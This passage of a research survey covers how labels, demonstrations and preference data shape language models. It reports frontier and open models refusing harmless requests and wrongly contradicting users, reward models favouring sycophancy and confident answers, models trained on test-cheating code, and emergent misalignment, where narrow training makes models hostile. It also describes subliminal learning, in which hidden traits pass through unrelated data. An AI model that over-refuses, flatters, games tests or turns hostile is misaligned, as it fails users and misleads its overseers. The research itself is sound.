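Wen and colleagues tested whether pretrained models simply tolerate bad labels on these tasks by randomly corrupting gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with ICM's labels worked substantially better than prompts with the corrupted ones. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiments, in which random errors did less harm than systematic ones. But ICM's errors come from the model itself, which would probably have made many of them anyway. A prompt also holds too few examples for random errors to cancel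 out fully.

The most ambitious test was to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on production-quality human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

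The judge in this comparison was the reward model Anthropic used in production for Claude 4 Opus. If it had learned from human preferences, as such models usually do, people again set the standard indirectly. The reward models being compared were less evenly matched. With 5,000 pairs each, the Sonnet model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It scored 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were close to guessing. Good human labels evidently supplied information there that ICM could not find in the pretrained model.

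### How much of the method is needed

Much simpler methods worked nearly as well. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, used the same datasets and put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many gold labels. They then used the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next and removed contradictions, which closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

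This supports the pointing view, because random labels can show a model what kind of question to answer but not what the answers are. It also makes ICM's results less remarkable. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues' model scored about 75% with no examples, so there was little left to elicit.

The pattern changed when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Gold labels then raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while in most cases the unsupervised methods either did not improve or fell to near chance. They conclude that larger training runs probably teach the model something new. A developer who tested training with only 2,000 labels could easily have decided that human labels were no longer worth buying.

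They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA experiment, because the consistency rule grouped answers by whether their correct labels matched. For example, four of the answers to a question about European cities were London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all wrong. The rule forced the method to give all four the same label, so if it recognized one as false, it had to label the other three false too. Wen and colleagues report that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule, which suggests that the leak explains only part of their result.

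ICM was also difficult to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled 256 examples. Someone without gold labels to measure accuracy would not have known when to stop.

### What the model has no way to guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The poem that mentioned the sun was always the right answer, but the prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

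Llama surely has the concept of a poem that mentions the sun, but it had no information linking that concept to this person's idea of a better poem. Its own labels could not reveal the link, however coherent they were. The person has to supply it by labelling some pairs or stating the rule.

Real instructions contain many choices of this kind. A school has to decide how much sugar is too much, and OpenAI had to decide whether InstructGPT's contractors should put helpfulness or truthfulness first. A pretrained model may understand every option without knowing which one the commissioner chose. People also made such choices for ICM when they wrote the words "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" in its prompts.

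### When another concept stands out more

The prompt for the sun poems did not include the preference. An unsupervised method can also fail when the prompt specifies exactly what to judge, if another concept is more *salient*, meaning that it stands out more to the model. The labels may then be coherent but describe the wrong concept.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets to test this and two other difficulties. Some of the methods it tests use prompts, including a variant of ICM that needs less compute and reuses the model's own predictions. Others use *probes*, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity. Most of the probes were trained without labels, but one was trained on easy labelled comparisons of numbers, in the hope that it would learn a general signal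 for truth.

**Salient features other than truth.** The researchers added a professor's opinion to GSM8K problems, which agreed at random with the right or the wrong solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Another test asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The model may not have known many of the facts, whereas political leaning is often clear from the wording. But if ignorance were the only problem, the answers would be guesses and would not consistently match political leaning.

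The Civil Comments data showed a similar pattern. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments, but every method except the one that reused predictions followed toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. They made the training set 50%, 99% or 100% safe, since real attacks are rare. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe data, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. This probe had an advantage because it never used the imbalanced data.

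On GSM8K, two kinds of unsupervised probe worked at least as well when every training solution was wrong as they did with a balanced mix, but much worse when every solution was right. The researchers had expected both imbalances to hurt performance.

**Impossible tasks.** The third dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths, which would be 50% if both kinds of claim received the same scores. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, adds that the method based on recycled predictions ended up marking all the liberal answers correct.

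The two remedies tested helped only sometimes. One combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some had found the right concept. The other added the easy labelled examples to unsupervised training. Only combinations of one type of probe followed factual accuracy more than political leaning, but they did not avoid the toxicity problem. No method did well on all three challenges.

The scoring favoured unsupervised probes, which can separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is which, because the researchers chose whichever labelling scored better. Other choices made the tests harder. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and mixing maths with politics was so artificial that some methods only learned to tell the two subjects apart. Canavan and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues had used for their main results.

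People most need these methods when they have no correct labels to check the results against, and fine-tuning would not remove this basic difficulty. They could still label a few cases where a likely rival concept gives a different answer, such as false left-wing statements and true right-wing ones, but as with the cows on beaches, someone first has to think of the rival concept.

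## What models learn from demonstrations besides the task

A label such as "toxic" records one judgement, but a demonstration is a whole answer, with a length, a layout and habits of phrasing as well as content. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model to predict each demonstration y from its prompt x, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is

−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

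where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Every token counts in the same way, so the model learns whatever regularly accompanies a good answer along with the answer itself.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the training data for Tülu 3, a chat model it built from Llama 3.1, so researchers can trace habits the model learned besides the task. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) noticed that the model often ended maths solutions with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, the phrase appears in 93% of answers to maths problems with two numbered parts, and there are more than 100,000 such examples. Models that the researchers trained on the same data without the phrase never used it. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, how often the models used it depended on the mix, as expected with cross-entropy loss.

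### How a behaviour gets tied to the wrong cue

A stray closing phrase is harmless, but the same process can determine when a model refuses, writes code or contradicts the user. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a chunk often have unplanned similarities, which become spurious cues for the behaviour, as grass did for cows. The cow pictures had a definite right answer, but a demonstration of a refusal shows that refusing is right in one case and rarely shows when it would be wrong.

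CoCoNot, a part of Tülu 3's training data, has about 11,000 examples that teach the model to challenge users' mistakes. About 250 of them reject false claims about inventions. For example, the answer to "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" is that James Watt did not invent the airplane. These demonstrations are correct, but the trained model applied the pattern to true claims as well. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

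Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining models with different amounts of this data. The error became less common when they removed rejections of false claims or added correct answers about real inventions. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced the error, so examples on other subjects had contributed. All the retrained models still rejected over 90% of false claims, so developers could reduce the error without losing the behaviour they wanted.

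### Finding the cues

To find such errors without knowing the cues in advance, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF. Its user describes a type of failure, such as wrongly contradicting people, and the tool repeats three steps:

1. It picks up to five features of prompts, such as a technical subject or a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and has a language model write prompts with those features.
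2. It sends the prompts to the model under test, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. It keeps the worst cases and picks their features more often in the next round.

A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the source of a bad answer. It finds the 1,000 training answers whose features most closely match those of the bad answer, then counts which features their prompts share. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. TURF found formal, elaborate vocabulary in the prompts of 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

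These cues can also distort test scores. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other maths data. Most answers in that dataset use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning made the model use the library 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.

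### Leading models and larger models

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on leading models from late 2025. The table shows what percentage of each search's 75 prompts produced the failure.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores other needs, such as distress | Unneeded code | Unneeded maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
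| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These scores don't measure how often the models fail in normal use, because the search keeps the prompts that cause the most trouble. A score of 100 means that SURF found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, and a low score may only mean that the search went badly. But the failures were not flukes, because the models generally still failed in tens of per cent of cases when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each new version 100 times. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude, which describe how it should behave, greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

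Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the oddest answer when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It also said no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Would 2+5=7?". The model seems to have learned to treat the wording as a cue. Anthropic's training data are private, so nobody outside the company can trace the cue to its source, and the explanation for the commercial models is an inference from Tülu 3.

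Larger models can also learn habits from demonstrations that their trainers may not have intended. Ai2 fine-tuned three sizes of Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same demonstrations. Murray and colleagues tested each model for three habits: giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, writing code without an introduction after the words "Write a Python function", and using a particular solution format for maths problems with a character's backstory. They added each cue to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the habit appeared. All three models had clearly learned the habits, though the smallest followed the cues most consistently.

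Three habits are too few to establish a trend with model size. Still, the result makes sense, because the same training data contains no more exceptions to the cue for a larger model than for a small one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

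Someone who inspects the data can see formal vocabulary and LaTeX, but demonstrations written by another model can also carry traits that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues, who reported this in *Nature* in 2026, call it *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard replies that contain anything but numbers in the right format. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

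A shared starting model matters because the same weights that produce numbers also produce opinions about animals. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where the small change Δ makes it favour cats. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A small step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and Δ is

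Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even though the numbers have nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears. The argument also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, so it applies less directly to one that only received an instruction.

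*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested whether a teacher model passes a preference to its student through arbitrary connections inside the network. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The student's preference shifted 1.9 times as much as it did without noise in a Gemma model, and 1.3 times as much in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the effect if it depended on meaningful associations, such as between cats and the number nine.

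In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much it matters that the teacher and student share a starting point. They used small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase in those cases.

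| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is much weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

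Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights but appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. The effect also depended on the system prompt used in the test. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt from training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

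They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. With about 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalizing large weight changes and using more distinct examples also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained model adopts a simple general change, such as a liking for cats, because it has less room to learn the details of the numbers. Tang and colleagues also produced transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

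Filtering the text is a poor defence against this. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

### Whether human annotators leave similar traces

In all of these experiments, models wrote the labels. A human annotator shares no weights with the model that learns from her, so the argument about shared initialization doesn't apply. Her opinions could still subtly affect her choices, and a model might learn those opinions from conversations about unrelated topics.

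Researchers tested this using the PRISM ratings of chatbot replies. They used ratings by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and only from conversations in which the raters had not been steered towards values or controversy. For each country, they trained a separate copy of a small language model on about 600 comparisons between a reply that a rater had scored highly and one that the same rater had scored poorly. They then compared the models' answers on international opinion surveys with the answers of people in each country.

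The models did not reliably take on their raters' opinions. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models were about 0.02 closer to their own country than to the others, while the Chilean and Mexican models were 0.03 and 0.02 further from their own. All four confidence intervals included zero. Differences in style were also slight. A classifier distinguished the American model's writing from the British model's with 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

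This evidence is reassuring but weak, because the model had only half a billion parameters and 600 comparisons may be too few to convey an opinion. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that pretraining influenced them more than the raters did.

### Whose identity a student claims

Models trained on another model's ordinary answers sometimes claim to be that model. In 2026, researchers tested whether such claims come from the style of the answers or from the model that wrote them. They had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini answer 1,000 everyday requests while imitating one another, then fine-tuned three other models on those answers. In one condition, a model learned from answers that Gemini had written in Claude's style.

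When one model wrote answers in imitation of another, students trained on those answers moved towards the imitated model in style but not in the identity they claimed. Across 36 such students, claims to belong to the writer's model family were 17.7 percentage points more common than after training on human answers. Claims to belong to the imitated model's family were 0.3 points more common than after training on the writer's normal answers (confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2).

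The 17.7 points overstate what the students took from the writer, because training on human answers alone made all three models much less likely to state their original identity. The imitations were also incomplete, and a classifier still usually attributed the students' writing to the real writer. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a partial exception among the students and sometimes claimed the imitated identity, mainly when Gemini had written the data. So when a developer asks one model to write training data in another's voice, the first model's traits may not disappear.

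### Narrow training with broad effects

Demonstrations can also change a model's behaviour far outside their subject. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on answers containing insecure code, the models gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

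The demonstrations need not be harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect by training on insecure code and on examples of cheating at tasks, then found it again after training on unusual tastes in art and music. In one example, the answer to a question about favourite music was "Out-of-tune recorder solos." Training on popular tastes had no such effect. It is hard to explain this result by saying that the model learned harm from harmful examples. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still picks up signs of malicious intent in the data, which shift it away from its usual helpful character in general.

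The educational prompts show that the same kind of code can teach a model different things depending on the request it answers. A hidden flaw fits a careless or malicious author when the user asked for working code, but a helpful author would write the same flawed program for a teacher who asked for one to show a class. The context of a demonstration therefore conveys part of the intent, and a model trained without that context can learn only from the output.

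### Stating the purpose in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses this. Developers leave the demonstrations unchanged but tell the model in the training prompts to show the unwanted trait. They remove that instruction when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. With "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The training answers were identical in both cases, but the model mainly generalised the habit that the instruction had not explained.

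The instruction may work by lowering the loss on the trait. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 without an instruction to do so and 0.9 with one. The instruction reduces the loss on that choice from 4.6 to 0.1, and training pushes the model towards Spanish about ten times less strongly. If this account is right, only an instruction that makes the trait more likely should work, and the experiments mostly support that. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three of Tan and colleagues' datasets, while the models still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention flawed code had no such effect.

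Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to more ordinary problems with training data:

- **Cheating on tests.** Every demonstration was a program that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. With a prompt that asked for exactly that, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained without it.
- **A spurious cue.** In restaurant reviews selected for training, any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. Telling the model to rate such reviews higher during training recovered most of the accuracy that the cue had cost.
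- **Toxic replies by people.** The demonstrations were persuasive but abusive Reddit comments. Four of the five instructions asking for abuse made the trained model less abusive than adding a safety instruction only at test time.

The Reddit test is the most relevant to human labels because people wrote its demonstrations. Developers could keep what was useful in the comments without paying anyone to rewrite them.

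The method is sensitive to wording. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest trying candidate instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. In four of their five tests, the correlation between this measure and success was between 0.57 and 0.90. The measure did not predict success in the fifth, where the model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

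Inoculation also doesn't erase the trait. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under some system prompts about writing code, though nothing in those prompts asked for misalignment. The models may have learned to show the trait only after certain triggers, which a user could include by accident. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of triggers by giving the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral or unrelated prompts, or prompts that negate the instruction.

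Someone also has to know about the trait to describe it. Ai2's developers could have explained in the prompt that the James Watt questions had false premises, but they would first have had to foresee that the model would deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod.

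## What preference labels reward

Unlike a demonstration, a preference label gives the model nothing to copy. It records an annotator's choice but not her reasons.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A answers correctly and confidently in 180 words, with a bulleted list. Response B answers incorrectly and hesitantly in 60 words of prose. The annotator picks A. She may have cared about accuracy, length, tone, format or any combination of these, so the label has 15 possible explanations.

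More pairs like this one don't rule out any of the possible explanations for the annotators' choice. If annotators choose the response like A 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward one point higher than the other response. Reward models can assign that point to different attributes and fit the labels equally well. The table shows what three such models predict for a new pair, in which the accurate response is the short, hesitant one without a list.

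| What earns the one-point lead | Predicted chance that A wins | Predicted chance that the accurate response wins in the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 73% | 73% |
| Length alone | 73% | 27% |
| Accuracy, length, tone and format, a quarter point each | 73% | 38% |

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that developers can't determine the true reward from comparisons, however many they collect, and that a spurious feature can look the same as a relevant one. Only pairs in which the two features don't vary together help to distinguish them. Real datasets contain some such pairs, so researchers can at least estimate which features are associated with a response being preferred.

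### Finding features without guessing them first

The simplest way to find out what preference labels reward is to pick a feature, such as politeness, and check whether annotators prefer it, but this only tests features the researchers thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that identifies the features from the data.

A dataset's *measurable preferences* are the ways in which its paired responses differ, and its *expressed preferences* are the differences that predict which response annotators chose. If both responses in every pair give secular advice about marriage, annotators can't express a preference for traditional advice, even if they have one.

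The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences. This small network has to rebuild each difference from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair, which pushes each feature towards a single recognisable contrast.
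2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the model's answers correlate with the feature's values.
3. For each remaining feature, the researchers fit a regression:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, positive if A has more of the feature and negative if B does, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Longer responses often win and tend to contain more lists, so including ℓ stops the regression from attributing to lists an advantage that comes from length.

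Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how much annotators reward accuracy.

To see how much the features leave out, the researchers compared them with a fine-tuned reward model using AUC, a measure of prediction that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. The features' gain over chance was therefore 0.200, or 93% of the reward model's 0.216. Across five datasets, the features averaged 67% of the reward model's gain.

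The figure for HH-RLHF was only 30%, so a few readable phrases do not capture most of what a reward model learns from that dataset. Some of what they leave out may depend on how well a response suits its prompt, which the features do not measure.

Another check comes from part of one dataset, where annotators wrote down why they chose a response. At least one of the response pair's active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for inactive features.

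### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The table shows some of the features that predicted annotators' choices. Each figure is the difference between a response's chance of being chosen when it has more of the feature and its chance when the other response has more, controlling for length. For refusals, a figure of −31 points means that annotators choose the refusal roughly 35% of the time and the response that doesn't refuse 65%.

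| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
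| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena's visitors voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators voted for them when the request was violent or illegal. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture averages the conflicting preferences, just as it averages disagreements between annotators within one dataset.

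Some differences between datasets come from the responses rather than the annotators. PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, used the same instruction for conversations about values. But PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's replies came from one model that had to write four replies with diverse values, so they differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

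The result for sustainability shows how a reward model can learn the wrong preference from sensible labels. In one example, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response urged them to rent or buy second-hand. Annotators probably disliked the irrelevant advice. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

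### Changing a thousand labels

The refusal feature on LMArena was strongest where one chatbot had turned down a harmful or sexual request and the other had complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for this feature and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%. Its performance on the rest of the test, including maths and instruction following, did not change significantly.

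The original score was far below chance, so the reward model had learned to rate unsafe replies above safe ones. A fairly small set of labels could reverse much of that, but the test may overstate the improvement. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals were always the right answer in this part of RewardBench 2, with an odds ratio of 161. A reward model could therefore raise its score by rating apologies higher, without getting better at recognising harm. Testing it on harmless requests that a chatbot ought to answer would show whether this had happened.

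The voters probably chose what they wanted, since people who asked for an explicit story picked the reply that contained one. By swapping the labels, the researchers replaced the voters' intent with that of a developer who wants a safe chatbot.

Movva and colleagues caution that the features they found correlate with voters' choices but may not have caused them. For example, voters might dislike the lecturing tone of refusals more than the refusals themselves. This distinction matters for understanding people, but it helps developers little, because a reward model can learn any feature that predicts the label, whether or not that feature caused the choice.

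### What one reward model learned

A feature of the labels does not always appear to the same degree in the reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured what training on HH-RLHF changed by comparing two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on data about summaries, web answers and simple instructions, but only one was also trained on HH-RLHF.

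GPT-4 Turbo marked the dataset's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what HH-RLHF was meant to teach. The researchers called the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, "spoiler" features. They then fitted the equation

score = αᵢ + Σ β_f t_f,

where αᵢ is a baseline for pair i and t_f is 1 if the response has feature f and 0 if it does not. Each β_f estimates how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same.

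Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but did not disappear. The labels therefore conveyed much of what the developers intended, but not all of it.

The trained model still disagreed with the annotators on 26% of pairs, down from 43%. The annotators may have been wrong on some of these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models had contradicted them, compared with 86% of the pairs where both had agreed with them. But language models may share biases that people lack, so this doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong.

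Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell by three points. Tone had a small effect on the scores. When the rewording made the preferred response sound less positive, the odds of the reward model switching to the other response rose by about 13%.

### Length, confidence and flattery in newer reward models

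*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 report by Singhal and colleagues that reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. The same year, Sharma and colleagues found that preference models often favour answers that agree with the user over correct ones. Developers have since tried to remove such biases from their data.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one from OpenAssistant. Its test for length bias used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded correct one of about 480. Padding a correct answer should not change how often a reward model scores it above the incorrect one.

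Changing the length of the answers changed the result for all five models. The older model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it usually chose the right answer when that answer was made longer. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and more often preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

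All five models also favoured answers that sounded confident. Given two wrong answers, they preferred the one stated directly to the one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began with that phrase, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. HH-RLHF's annotators also disfavoured answers that expressed uncertainty, and a reward model trained on such labels could learn to penalise honest doubt along with evasion.

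To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a user's suggestion to each one.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

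The best newer model still abandoned about a quarter of its correct answers. The older model agreed with users about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, which looks more like confusion than flattery.

Instructions against sycophancy may not be enough to prevent it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the preferences of Gemma, a language model that chose between responses guided by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to reward it.

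### When such a preference is a mistake

Preferring long or confident answers can be reasonable, because length and confidence can be evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose only one of two answers is correct, and the longer one is correct in 60% of such pairs. An annotator who can't check the facts should choose the longer answer. Even a reward model that could check the facts may learn from her choices to reward length. Length also stops being useful evidence once training has taught a chatbot to pad its answers.

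Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it adds no information about a response's true quality once the prompt and the response's other features are known. To apply this definition, researchers need evidence of quality besides the preference label.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM. Among replies to the same prompt, a reply one standard deviation longer than average received 5.6 more points out of 100. The median reply had 57 words, so many of the longer ones may have contained more of what the user needed. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ones, which suggests that the preference is partly real taste and varies between people. Preferences about formatting vary too. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators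 prefer paragraphs to lists, although most have a strong preference for lists.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer. The researchers then took 300 of the pairs that twelve of the lawyers had judged, replaced the weaker document in each with a version longer than the better one, and had the same lawyers judge them again. The share of choices favouring the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

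If quality adds Q points to the chance of winning and length adds or subtracts L, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

so L is 13.3 points and Q is 7.0. By this estimate, about two thirds of the better document's original advantage went with length. But Yang and colleagues warn that this need not be bias, since the longer replacements may also have contained more useful analysis. An independent check of the legal content would help to settle it. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) made a comparison of this kind and found that preferred answers to clinical cases were longer but tended to score worse on safety.

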